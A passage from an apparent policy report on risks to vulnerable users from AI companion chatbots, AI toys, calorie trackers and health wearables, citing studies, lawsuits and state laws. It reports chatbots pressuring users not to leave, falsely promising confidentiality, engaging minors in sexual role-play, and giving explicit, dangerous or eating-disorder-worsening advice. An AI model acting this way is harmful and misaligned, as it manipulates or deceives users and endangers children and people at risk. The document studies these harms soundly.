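The effect size is the difference from the neutral farewell divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual results vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

Curiosity explained why the hint worked, and anger explained some of the extra messages in all five groups. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. Participants repeated that they wanted to leave in 75% of them and replied politely in 43%, sometimes reassuring the chatbot.

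The hint that there was one more thing to say kept people for 82 extra seconds on average, which is a large effect statistically but not a long time. Results varied so widely within each group that a minority of long stays probably accounts for much of the increase. The comparison also somewhat favours the hint, because the neutral farewell ended the conversation while the hint left it unfinished, and most people would answer a friend who said the same thing. A friendly question would have been a stricter comparison because it also invites a reply.

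A final experiment found that the same tactics could hurt the company by making people more likely to feel manipulated, to say they would stop using the app and to speak badly of it.

None of the participants in the 15-minute experiment were children, so it doesn't measure the effect on them. Children are curious and polite too, so the effect probably extends to them, but we don't know whether it is larger. The audit is more informative about children because it recorded what the apps wrote. A child using the same version of an app would have received the same replies, unless the app treated accounts registered to minors differently.

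### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Emotional dependence takes longer than 15 minutes to develop. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, neutral voice or emotionally expressive voice) with a choice of topics (personal, impersonal or unrestricted).

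Questionnaires measured loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4, time with other people from 0 to 5, and emotional dependence on the chatbot from 1 to 5. The results below are regression coefficients, which estimate how much a score changes with each factor when the other factors stay the same.

At equal daily use, people who heard the more humanlike, expressive voice were slightly less lonely than text users (−0.03) and less dependent (−0.11). But they also talked for longer, 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4, and longer use was associated with worse results. The comparison at equal use leaves out any effect of the extra time.

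People who chatted for longer each day ended the study lonelier (0.03), more dependent (0.10) and with less social contact (−0.05), even after the researchers adjusted for starting scores. These results don't establish that heavy use causes harm, because the researchers had not assigned anyone to heavy use. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week, for example, might have become lonelier and talked to the chatbot more as a result.

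People given personal topics ended slightly lonelier (0.03) but less dependent (−0.06) than those who could choose their topics. Across all groups, loneliness and social contact both fell slightly. The study had no group without a chatbot, so the time of year could explain both changes.

The trial is even weaker evidence about children than the goodbye experiment, because the average participant was 40, about 72% had never used a companion chatbot, and ChatGPT was not playing a character. The association with daily use is a reason for companies to monitor how long minors talk to a companion, but they can't use it to determine how much time is too much.

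### Which comes first, distress or use

There is also evidence that chatbots help. Fang and colleagues cite studies in which even short-term use reduced loneliness, and one in which a chatbot may have helped to prevent suicides. De Freitas and colleagues attribute the reduction in loneliness to feeling heard. For younger children, the evidence is mostly about learning. The Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), an American consumer group and one of the sharpest critics of AI toys, acknowledges research in which chatbots improved children's language and literacy, according to The National (2025).

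Sceptics argue that distress leads people to chatbots, not the reverse. A lonely teenager has more reason than a popular one to open a companion app, so surveys would find more loneliness among users even if the app had no effect on them. The four-week trial is compatible with this view, because the participants who were lonelier at the end were mostly those who had been lonelier at the start.

Deaths raise the same difficulty, because companion apps have hundreds of millions of users, some of whom would have died by suicide even if they had never used one. A death after heavy use therefore does not prove that the chatbot caused it, though the transcript may show that the chatbot made matters worse.

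The argument is weaker against the last step, the mishandled crisis. If distress brings teenagers to chatbots, a companion app will have more teenage users in crisis than most other products do, and its maker has more reason to prepare. Causation can also run both ways, since a teenager may start chatting because she is lonely and then see her friends even less.

The rarity of a harm also doesn't settle what to do about it. Suppose, using invented figures, that an app has a million teenage users, one in 500 tells the chatbot about suicidal thoughts in a given month, and the chatbot responds properly 98% of the time. That month, 40 users would get a bad response after disclosing suicidal thoughts. A ban would take the app away from all million users to protect those 40, whereas a better crisis response would barely affect the others.

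### Tests with invented minors and real toys

Adults can pose as children to test what a chatbot writes to someone who claims to be young, without exposing a child to it. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes an entry in MIT's AI Risk Repository alleging that Character.AI chatbots engaged in grooming and sexualised role-play with users posing as minors. The entry does not give the number of conversations, so it cannot show how often this happened.

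Jones also describes a test by PIRG's education fund and the Consumer Federation of America in which a Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist said, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." That is false for any chatbot, because the company stores the conversation.

PIRG has also tested AI toys, and in 2025 it found that some makers had added safeguards, but that these varied in quality and could fail completely. One toy discussed sexual topics at length and raised ideas the testers had not mentioned, and two sometimes discouraged testers from leaving, according to an extract in FlowingData (2025).

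The following year PIRG tested seven toys. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that two of them, the GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, gave sexually explicit answers and told testers where to find dangerous objects. The panda listed ten places in a house to look for knives. Both toys' filters became less reliable as conversations went on, so a reviewer who asked each toy only a few forbidden questions might have passed them.

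The testers were adults looking for faults. Few toddlers would start a conversation about sex, though many five-year-olds might ask where the knives are. Two of the seven toys failed, which shows that unsafe products reached the shops, but seven toys are too few to estimate how common such products are. The tests found that toys gave dangerous answers but did not show that any child had been injured.

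Talking toys reach young children, who mostly don't use chatbot apps. Rachel Franz of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, told NPR that young children are especially exposed to invasion of privacy and to false trust and friendship, and that the toys may displace human contact and play (OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025)). Text on the box will not correct a three-year-old who believes that a toy bear is alive, whereas a teenager can at least learn that a companion is software.

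In January 2026, Common Sense Media, a non-profit that studies children's technology, advised parents to keep AI toys away from children under five and to use "extreme caution" for ages 6 to 13 (Klein, 2026, *'Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies'*). In Britain, Mortimer (2026), in *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny*, reported at least 28 AI chatbot toys on sale with no evidence of safety testing. The toy bunny under investigation had given sexualised answers, although its sellers marketed it for toddlers.

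### Character.AI: allegations and settlements

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, over the death by suicide of her 14-year-old son. She also sued Google, Google's parent company and the two founders of Character Technologies. She alleged that the app was defective and had caused his death. The defendants argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred her claims, and that the app was not a product under product-liability law.

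In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed to the gathering of evidence, without deciding whether any of the allegations were true. According to the court record, as described in *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), she was not prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. She held that the app was a product for claims about defects in the app, such as the alleged lack of age checks and reporting tools, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it.

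The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and Garcia withdrew the case on 15 October with prejudice, so she cannot bring it again. Three other family suits, in Texas, Colorado and New York, ended in the same way that month. The Colorado parents' daughter began using AI chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. At least some of these cases were part of a wider settlement with numerous families. The terms of Garcia's settlement are not on the public record.

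A settlement doesn't establish whether the company did anything wrong. By late October 2026, no court had found any chatbot company liable for a death or injury.

Kentucky's attorney general alleges that in 2025 Character.AI's chatbots encouraged users, including children, to starve and harm themselves. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, could not reproduce the behaviour, but the company had added safety measures by then, so this is weak evidence about the earlier version. A separate investigation by several states identified "potential" violations of consumer and privacy law. Florida and at least six other states have sued OpenAI, and none of those cases had produced a ruling by late October.

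Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to The Character.AI Team's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Two days later, 40 attorneys general asked the court to protect users in any sale. The company had by then restricted what minors could do on the app, but the restrictions are voluntary and incomplete, and a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

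Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the auction for the platform with a bid of over $32 million, and the court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December. Adult users' chat histories will move to the new owner with their accounts, but the accounts and data of under-18s will not (The Character.AI Team, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Character.AI says the buyer will keep running the service and is not a data broker, but the buyer will still get the conversations of adults who believed the "therapist".

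Jones wants the court to go further and pause the sale of the data and the AI models until it knows how the company built them. If the company trained its models on children's conversations it had no right to use, leaving out the children's accounts would not remove what the models learned.

### Replika: findings about data, not injury

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted against Replika much earlier and on different grounds. In February 2023 it ordered the American company Luka to stop offering the chatbot in Italy, and in 2025 it fined Luka €5 million. According to its press release, Garante privacy's *AI* (2025), Luka had not identified a legal basis for using people's data, its privacy policy was inadequate, and it had no age checks, although it claimed to exclude minors. Luka later added age checks, which the regulator still found deficient. An appeal was pending when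 the regulator announced the fine.

These are findings by a regulator, so they carry more weight than the allegations against Character.AI. But they concern how Luka handled data, and the regulator did not have to show that Replika had harmed a child.

Luka had also failed to assess the risks to minors, according to Digital Policy Alert, and after registering, users could change their date of birth without any check.

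European data protection law should have flagged Replika before release, because an app that stores intimate conversations from many users, some of them children, meets at least three of the nine criteria for an impact assessment. The EU's AI Act would have helped less, since the Commission does not treat text companions as specifically high-risk. The United States, where Character.AI is based, had no general requirement for such a company to assess the risks to children before launch.

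The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began asking about those risks in September 2025, when it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test companion chatbots before and after release, make money from engagement, approve characters and enforce age limits. The orders do not imply that any company broke the law, because the FTC issued them under its power to conduct studies without a specific law enforcement purpose (FTC, 2025). It does not appear to have published any results. Curi (2026) reports in *Scoop* that the FTC also demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026 over recent safety incidents. This appears to be a separate matter.

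### Laws for companion chatbots

With no federal law on companion chatbots, twelve American states had passed their own by September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

California's Senate Bill 243 has applied since January 2026. It covers AI systems that give humanlike answers, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. A company offering such a chatbot must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the company must make clear that the chatbot is AI. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must also take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit material and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue.

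As passed in 2025, the law addresses the crisis at the end of the thirteen-year-old's story more directly than the steps that led to it. It did not prohibit the hints and pleas in the goodbye study. Several later laws do restrict them for minors. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, compare the twelve:

| Duty | Usual trigger | States |
|---|---|---|
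| Disclose that the user is talking to AI | Offering a covered chatbot | All 12, with different timing |
| Detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to help | The user expresses them | All 12 |
| Extra protection for minors, such as limits on sexual content, engagement rewards or emotional manipulation | The company knows, or has reason to know, that the user is a minor | All except New York and Rhode Island, with varying details |
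| Estimate users' ages | Offering a covered chatbot; in Georgia, only in proportion to the risk of sexually explicit material | Colorado and Georgia |
| Keep the chatbot away from minors | It is reasonably foreseeable that it can engage in specified harmful interactions | Connecticut |

Most of the laws cover only chatbots that seem human and maintain a relationship over time. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska use broader definitions that cover any software simulating human conversation, with exceptions for business tools and other narrow functions. A broad definition makes sense because teenagers can also confide in a chatbot designed for something else, such as homework help.

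The laws also differ on what should happen after the first referral to a helpline. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require a further response when a user's crisis is severe or continues, and Oregon's must draw on clinical expertise. Without such a requirement, a chatbot could comply by repeatedly showing the same telephone number, even if the crisis continued.

Most of these laws are weakest in how they determine when protections for minors apply. A thirteen-year-old who enters a false date of birth gets the adult version, and a company that asks few questions has less reason to know that a user is a minor. Colorado closes this gap by requiring commercially reasonable age estimation, though this takes away some of users' privacy. Connecticut's law instead depends on what the chatbot is capable of. This standard is closer to a safety test before release, and it is harder to meet because the makers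 of a language model can rarely rule out a harmful conversation.

The laws protect adults less than children. A recently widowed man who talks to a companion chatbot every night is entitled to be told that it is AI and to get a referral if he mentions suicide. In most of the twelve states, the rules against manipulative engagement would not protect him, however vulnerable he is.

In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026), who works at a technology policy think tank, opposes much of this legislation. She argues that bans and age verification did not work for social media, and that differing state laws would complicate compliance without protecting children. She prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. Parental controls seem least likely to help a teenager who hides the app from her parents, but the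 crisis procedures in all twelve laws are the kind of targeted safeguard Ambrose favours.

Companies have been trying to influence the definitions in chatbot laws. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies want rules that would exempt some of their key products. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 100 chatbot bills before state legislatures, and a definition that favours companies in one state can serve as a model for another.

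Talking toys avoid one of these problems because they are made for children, so nobody has to estimate the user's age. California plans to pause sales of AI chatbot toys for under-16s from 1 January 2027, according to *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (2026) on the toy-trade blog toynews-online.biz. The pause would depend on the type of product and its intended users, so it would also stop sales of the five toys in PIRG's latest test that did not give the explicit and dangerous answers.

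Retailers have moved faster than most lawmakers. Ulanoff (2026), in *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store*, reports that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's withdrew two of the toys PIRG had tested, and that in early December Amazon began removing many more and introduced safety checks for new ones.

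## Calorie and activity trackers used by people with eating disorders

Calorie and activity trackers are hard to judge because a feature that harms one user may help another or make no difference. The users most at risk have an eating disorder, such as anorexia, in which people severely restrict what they eat, or bulimia, in which they binge and then try to make up for it by vomiting, fasting or exercising. Researchers use the broader term "disordered eating" for similar behaviour in people who may have no diagnosis.

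### How a motivating feature can do harm

MyFitnessPal, a calorie-counting app, appears in more of the research than any other named tracker. The user sets a weight goal and logs each meal, and the app compares the total with a daily calorie budget. Activity trackers such as Fitbit do much the same with steps and workouts. Setting goals and monitoring progress are ordinary techniques for changing behaviour, and they often work. *Associations Between the Use of Fitness and Diet Tracking Technology* (Moody, Ross and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of trackers and disordered eating, cites evidence that they reduce inactivity and encourage healthy eating.

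Suppose a woman who already eats too little opens the same app. She may try to stay as far below the calorie budget as she can and count every unused calorie as a success. If the app praises her for finishing under budget, it rewards her for restricting. A logging streak gives her a reason to turn down dinner with friends, because she can't accurately record a meal that someone else cooked. When she goes over and the total turns red, she may skip the next meal or go for a run. If the app then adds the run to her budget, she can come to feel that she has to earn her food.

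Moody and colleagues summarise an interview study of 16 people with eating disorders who used MyFitnessPal. More than half felt obsessed with logging calories and compelled to do it. Participants felt they had to restrict their food to reach the app's goals, and purged if they went over.

Eikey (2021), in *Effects of diet and fitness apps on eating disorder behaviours*, interviewed 24 women aged 18 to 23, most of whom had never had a professional diagnosis and considered themselves recovered or in recovery. Eikey found that an app's visual cues don't always match the user's goals. A woman in recovery may need to eat more than the app's calorie budget allows, so the app shows her a warning colour when she follows her treatment plan.

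Warnings about eating too little can also fail. Some apps notify users who log very low intakes, but Moody and colleagues cite research in which people often found ways around such measures or took them as encouragement.

*Two ethical concerns about the use of persuasive technology for vulnerable people* discusses an imaginary MyFitnessPal user, Elisa, who has exercise bulimia, a compulsion to burn off food through exercise. Her self-worth depends heavily on what others think of her, and the paper treats this as a situational source of vulnerability that makes her susceptible to the disorder. In Luna's terms, one layer of vulnerability has produced another, and the app supplies the trigger through conditioning, rewarding a behaviour so that the user repeats it.

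*Desire to Be Underweight*, a small study of a weight-loss app's forum, suggests why the same calorie budget affects people differently. It identified 13 users who had set a goal that would leave them underweight and had written about how the app affected their disordered eating. Eight said the app helped, four said it made things worse and one said both. Seven of the eight who said it helped reported bingeing. The four who said it made things worse reported controlling or restricting their food, or having both anorexia and bulimia. A calorie budget may help people who binge to stop eating, but push people who restrict to eat even less than it allows.

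Thirteen people are far too few to establish this pattern. All of them wanted to be underweight, so some may have felt helped because the app was bringing them closer to that dangerous goal.

Therapists also use food records, for example in cognitive behavioural therapy for eating disorders, but they can ask why a patient skipped a meal. Moody and colleagues point out that trackers instead offer instant feedback, comparisons with other users and game-like rewards.

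### What patients, surveys and trials show

A 2017 survey by Levinson and colleagues covered 105 people at an American eating-disorder clinic, 78 of whom used MyFitnessPal. According to Moody and colleagues, 83% of these users said the app had contributed at least somewhat to their disorder, and about 30% said it had contributed very much. *Calorie tracking and energy balance* gives the first figure as 73%.

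Patients can't observe how ill they would have become without the app. Clinicians also don't see the people who counted calories and stayed well. Of the 24 women Eikey interviewed, 20 felt that their eating disorder had begun before they used the apps. The apps therefore probably didn't cause most of these disorders, though they could have prolonged or worsened them.

Cross-sectional studies survey people once and compare those who use trackers with those who don't. Of the eight that measured overall disordered eating, seven found more of it among users, and the exception studied college athletes. Moody and colleagues describe the differences as generally not large. But in one of the bigger surveys, of 1,357 adults, people who had used a calorie-tracking app scored 0.94 standard deviations higher than those who never had, a large difference by the usual convention.

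The reason for tracking seems to matter. In the same survey, people who tracked to change their weight or shape scored 0.74 standard deviations higher than those who tracked for their health. A British study of 321 school pupils, average age 13, found that monitoring exercise was unrelated to compulsive exercise, but feeling obliged to monitor it was related to several signs of compulsion.

None of this establishes whether the tracking or the eating disorder came first. Someone who is anxious about food has an obvious reason to download a calorie counter. In a Canadian study, people with an eating disorder diagnosis had about five times the odds of having used an activity tracker in the past year. That result is as consistent with people seeking out trackers because of their disorder as it is with trackers causing harm.

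Studies that followed people over time provide a little more evidence. Among 1,446 young Americans, those who used diet or activity apps in adolescence reported more disordered eating in early adulthood. A later follow-up with 138 of them found no link between disordered eating and the type of app, but disordered eating increased among those who used apps to manage their weight.

Randomised trials are the strongest evidence about cause, because chance determines who gets the tracker. Moody and colleagues found three:

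| Tracker and period | Participants | Result compared with no tracker | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitbit, 10 days | 262 female students in Australia | Less dietary restraint and binge eating, no difference in exercise dependence | Inadequate randomisation and a very short trial |
| MyFitnessPal, one month | About 200 female students in the US | No difference in disordered eating | Excluded people at high risk |
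| MyFitnessPal, 15 weeks spread over a year | 250 adults seeking to lose weight in New Zealand | No difference after 12 months | More than a fifth dropped out, and many did not use the app as instructed |

The American trial was the only one large enough to detect a difference reliably, but its results apply least to people with eating disorders. *Social media use and weight bias internalization*, which uses data from the same participants, reports that the trial excluded anyone with a current or past eating disorder, anyone who scored high on a screening questionnaire, and anyone who had monitored their diet in the past year. *Participant food tracking in psychiatric ketogenic metabolic therapy* reports that the trial's researchers acknowledged they might have found no harm because they had chosen low-risk participants.

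Patients' reports of harm and trials that show none can therefore both be accurate. Suppose, with invented figures, that an app has 10,000 users, 300 of whom have an eating disorder, and that it makes 180 of those 300 worse and affects nobody else. In a survey of the 300, 60% would blame the app. A trial that excluded them would show no harm. Even a trial that admitted everyone would probably miss the harm. Among 200 participants, about six would have an eating disorder, three of them would be given the app, and perhaps two would get worse, which would barely change the average for the 100 people in that group.

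People in the trials also had not chosen the app themselves and had it for a few weeks or months, whereas the women Eikey interviewed had used such apps for two and a half years on average. In another study, 68 female students used MyFitnessPal for eight weeks. More tracking at one point in the day predicted a stronger intention to restrict food later that day, but not the next day.

*Mobile weight self-monitoring adherence and eating behavior changes*, based on a 12-month trial, concludes that monitoring weight doesn't contribute to disordered eating if reminders are infrequent and unobtrusive. *Effectiveness of mHealth interventions targeting physical activity, sedentary behaviour, sleep or nutrition*, a meta-analysis of studies in young people, counts the one-month MyFitnessPal trial among those in which eating-disorder symptoms improved while anxiety and depressive symptoms got worse,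 but Moody and colleagues read the same trial as showing no difference in disordered eating.

Researchers conclude that tracker use is associated with disordered eating, but it is not yet known whether trackers make it worse. Giving calorie counters to people with anorexia to find out would be unethical. Researchers could instead ask a random half of the patients who already use one to stop, and see whether their symptoms ease.

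### Tessa before and after its upgrade

Tessa was a chatbot built to help prevent eating disorders, with funding from the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American non-profit. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a rule-based program, meaning that it chose from replies its designers had written in advance. It was intended for adult women at risk of developing an eating disorder. *Using Chatbot Technology to Improve Brazilian Adolescents' Body Image and Mental Health* reports that Tessa led users through eight ten-minute conversations condensed from an online therapy course, and that the programme reduced at-risk women's concerns about weight and shape. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said a randomised trial of Tessa had involved 700 women (Becker's Behavioral Health's *National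 Eating Disorder Association shuts down AI chatbot*).

The early version had faults too. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that Tessa was never purely rule-based, because it also used a proprietary algorithm to choose replies. When one user wrote that she hated her appearance and had no friends or achievements, Tessa answered, "Keep on recognising your great qualities!" The reply was useless to her, though it contained no diet advice.

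In 2022 Cass, the company that operated Tessa, added what it called an enhanced question-and-answer feature, which used generative AI and so let Tessa compose replies that nobody had written or checked. The following spring, NEDA told volunteers that it was closing its helpline after more than 20 years and would expand its use of Tessa.

In May 2023, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had recovered from an eating disorder, asked Tessa, the chatbot of the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), how it supported people with eating disorders, and it soon gave her weight-loss tips, including calorie limits, according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023). NEDA withdrew Tessa on 30 May, less than a day after Maxwell sent NEDA screenshots.

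NEDA and Cass disagreed about who was responsible. Cass's founder, Michiel Rauws, said that NEDA's contract covered the upgrade, while Thompson said that NEDA had never known of it and would not have approved it. She told TheWrap that the arrangement left "zero opportunity for generative programming" (*Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice*). NEDA also blamed "bad actors" for tricking the chatbot. That explanation is hard to accept, because Maxwell's first question to Tessa was one of the most predictable anyone could ask. Gizmodo reported that the psychologist Alexis Conason got similar advice.

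A reviewer assessing Tessa before the upgrade could have read every scripted reply and consulted a trial in which women had used those replies. This would have been unusually good evidence, but it covered only those replies. The upgrade did not change Tessa's name, purpose or intended users, so a questionnaire about purpose and users would have produced the same answers before and after. To detect the upgrade, a reviewer would have had to ask how the chatbot produced its replies and require Cass to report any change. The advice to British game studios to reopen an assessment whenever they change a feature would also have applied here.

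An earlier complaint shows that scripts can also change unnoticed. In October 2022 NEDA passed on screenshots in which Tessa urged a user to replace "unhealthy" snacks with healthy ones. Rauws said the advice came from the scripted text, but Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the original team, said her team had not written it. If both are right, the public version of Tessa contained scripts its designers had never seen.

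A general safety filter might have allowed the advice Maxwell received, because doctors give similar advice to many patients. According to Becker's Behavioral Health, the chatbot also warned against rapid weight loss and recommended professional help. The advice was dangerous because the chatbot gave it to people who had gone to an eating-disorder charity.

About 2,500 people had used Tessa, and outsiders cannot know how many received such replies or acted on them. Tessa gave dangerous advice to a vulnerable group, but no injury has been confirmed.

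Generated replies can also help people at risk of an eating disorder. *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms* (Xi, 2026) summarises a trial by Heinz and colleagues of a generative chatbot for adults with depression, anxiety or an elevated risk of eating disorders. Symptoms fell more among its users than among people on a waiting list. By contrast, nobody appears to have tested the generative version of Tessa before the public used it.

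### AI coaches from the makers of wearables

Google opened a preview of an AI coach for Fitbit users in 2025 and began releasing it worldwide on 19 May 2026. The coach uses Gemini models to write workout and meal plans, and Google promises "timely insights and nudges". Garmin, which makes sports watches, added nutrition tracking with AI features around the start of 2026. Oura, which makes a sensor ring, offers an AI adviser and analyses users' meal photos.

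Google's and Garmin's products let users set calorie or weight-loss targets, the feature that worries clinicians most. Google's app shows users how many calories they have left, and if they want to lose weight, their daily deficit depends on the intensity they choose, according to Google's help page. Garmin's customers can ask to lose a certain amount of weight in a certain number of weeks, according to Android Central's *Garmin's new AI dieting tools will tempt some athletes*. Garmin also advertises AI insights into how nutrition affects health and training.

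Oura's *Meals* (2026) describes a gentler design, in which the app labels a meal's protein, fibre, sugar and other components as low, moderate or high. It mentions no calorie count. A user who restricts food therefore has less to compete against, though someone with rigid rules about "clean" food might still try to avoid any meal labelled "high" for sugar or processing.

None of the companies' published instructions mentions eating disorders. During set-up, Google's coach asks about goals, starting point and obstacles. In the preview, users could choose whether to tell it about health conditions, according to Google's *Personal health coach built with Gemini*. Tom's Guide's *I had a long, frank conversation with an AI 'fitness coach'* reports that the set-up ended with a question about health conditions or concerns. Garmin's set-up starts with personal details and fitness and health targets,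 according to Tom's Guide's *Garmin launches nutrition tracking*.

Asking people an open question about their health conditions is a weak way to screen for eating disorders. Most of the women Eikey interviewed had no diagnosis to report, and someone who wants help eating less has a reason not to mention a diagnosis.

The exclusions are similarly broad. Google's coach is for adults only, and Google tells people not to use it "for a serious disease or condition". A woman with anorexia who wants a fitness plan may not think she is using the coach for a disease. Oura tells users to consult a doctor before making any changes to their nutrition or workouts, although its adviser is partly meant to suggest such changes. These statements describe each product's intended use, but they don't stop anyone from setting a dangerous goal.

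Google has been moving from daily goals to weekly ones, which may reduce the risk by giving users less reason to exercise when they are ill or exhausted just to meet that day's goal. Google also says that it consulted clinicians and did its own evaluation of the coach for safety, helpfulness, accuracy, relevance and personalisation. No independent group appears to have published a test of how any of these coaches responds to a user with an eating disorder.

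Such a test would be feasible. *The effectiveness and safety of a mobile application-based self-regulation intervention* describes a British trial that gave a weight-loss app to about 800 adults with obesity, compared them with a similar number who received only advice, and measured disordered eating, among other outcomes. But only 39% of participants reported their weight after six months. When so many people don't report, a trial's results could easily leave out those who did worst.

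Tests of general-purpose models give some idea of what to look for. *Safer for Whom?* (2026) tested three open-weight models on 97 real questions from an online community that promotes anorexia. Each question was asked on its own and with short descriptions of the user, and another language model graded the answers against clinical criteria. The models were generally more careful when the description said outright that the user was vulnerable, but they did not consistently detect vulnerability that was only implied. They also gave safer answers to users described as underweight, female or White. A Black man with bulimia and an average weight would therefore probably get less protection than the stereotypical patient.

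In *Food Noise & False Safety*, Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues (2026) worked with eating-disorder clinicians and found that certain wording in a request made unsafe answers more likely, because the models complied with what the user wanted. In *People ask AI chatbots for diet advice*, Chatterjee and Rascoe (2026) reported for NPR in December that chatbots' diet advice could be making some people's eating disorders worse.

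AI can apparently recognise an eating disorder from a clear description. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* cites a comparison in which ChatGPT-5 identified eating disorders in written case descriptions more consistently than clinicians did. Those descriptions present the symptoms together, whereas someone using an AI coach may say only that they want to lose weight for a wedding. But a wearable coach can have a record of falling weight, smaller meals and longer workouts, which a chatbot usually lacks. Its maker could use that record to stop recommending a calorie deficit, but this would require the sensitive kind of profiling discussed earlier.

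### Which frameworks would flag a calorie tracker

The frameworks described earlier give very different answers for a general calorie tracker used by adults and teenagers:

| Framework | Flagged? | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, banned practices | Only in an extreme case | Manipulation or exploitation of a disability, with significant harm likely |
| EU AI Act, high-risk class | Not in ordinary use | Diet coaching is not a listed use |
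| GDPR impact assessment | Yes | Health data, regular monitoring and scoring of many people |
| UK Children's Code | Yes, if under-18s are likely to use it | Use of children's data |
| Nokia Bell Labs checklist | Yes | An attempt to change habits, and possible effects on vulnerable groups |
| Canada's questionnaire | No | It covers only federal departments |

The voluntary checklist comes closest to identifying the danger, although the study behind it rated fitness tracking as low-risk. The GDPR is legally binding, but an assessor following its criteria could miss the red warning for eating more, just as they could miss the sleep tracker's streak. Trackers sold as wellness products are also subject to lighter rules than medical devices.

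American chatbot laws with broad definitions might cover AI coaches, but a request for a stricter diet may not look like the suicidal thoughts or self-harm that trigger the laws' crisis procedures.

It is more useful for an assessor to ask what the product does when someone chooses an unsafe goal. *Desire to Be Underweight* counted 1,261 users of one app whose goals would have left them underweight. The app could identify those goals from the height and weight it already held, so its maker could have refused them for everyone without working out who was ill.

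## Heart, sleep and infant monitors that send health alerts

Many wearables influence people by warning them that something may be wrong with their health or their baby's. A watch reports a possible heart problem, a ring gives last night's sleep a low score, or a sock sounds an alarm because a baby's oxygen level seems to have dropped. A correct warning can lead to treatment that prevents a stroke, but a false one can send a healthy person to hospital, and someone who is ill can decide to stay at home because no warning came.

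### From a flash of light to an alert

Most of these devices shine a light into the skin and measure how much comes back, a technique called photoplethysmography. Blood absorbs light, so the signal changes with each heartbeat, and software uses the timing of the beats to calculate the heart rate and look for an irregular rhythm. Devices that estimate blood oxygen compare red and infrared light, which blood absorbs differently depending on how much oxygen it carries.

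The Apple Watch's hypertension notice uses the same kind of signal less directly. According to Apple's 2025 submission to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the company first trained a model on watch data from over 86,000 people to recognise general features of pulse signals. It then used home blood pressure readings from more than 9,800 people to train the software to recognise which features go with hypertension. On the watch, the model gives each usable stretch of signal a risk score. The iPhone combines these scores over 30 days and notifies the user if the pattern suggests hypertension. The watch never measures blood pressure or displays a reading, according to Apple's *Hypertension Notifications Validation Paper* (2025).

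Apple had to decide how suspicious a pattern must be before the watch alerts the user. A lower threshold catches more people with hypertension but also alarms more people without it. Apple enrolled 2,229 adults with no diagnosis of hypertension, who wore the watch for 30 days and checked their blood pressure with a cuff. The watch alerted 41.2% of those who had hypertension (its sensitivity) and correctly gave no alert to 92.3% of those who didn't (its specificity).

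Apple set targets of only 30% sensitivity but 90% specificity for the trial, according to Japan's medical device regulator, the PMDA. The company was evidently more concerned about false alarms than missed cases. That is reasonable for a feature that millions of people use, but the watch misses nearly six in ten people with hypertension.

### Why a good detector raises false alarms

Someone who gets an alert wants to know how likely they are to have hypertension. Neither sensitivity nor specificity answers this, because it also depends on how common the condition is among people like them. University of Utah Health's *New Study Reveals Gaps in Smartwatch's Ability* (2026) describes an analysis that applied Apple's results to American adults who were unaware of having high blood pressure. About 14% of those under 30 had it, compared with 45% of those aged 60 and over. For 1,000 users in each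 group, the calculation is as follows:

| | Under 30 | 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| People with hypertension | 140 | 450 |
| Correct alerts (41.2% of them) | 58 | 185 |
| People without hypertension | 860 | 550 |
| False alerts (7.7% of them) | 66 | 42 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 47% | 81% |

The detector is equally accurate in both columns, but more than half of the alerts to younger users are false because so many more of these users are healthy.

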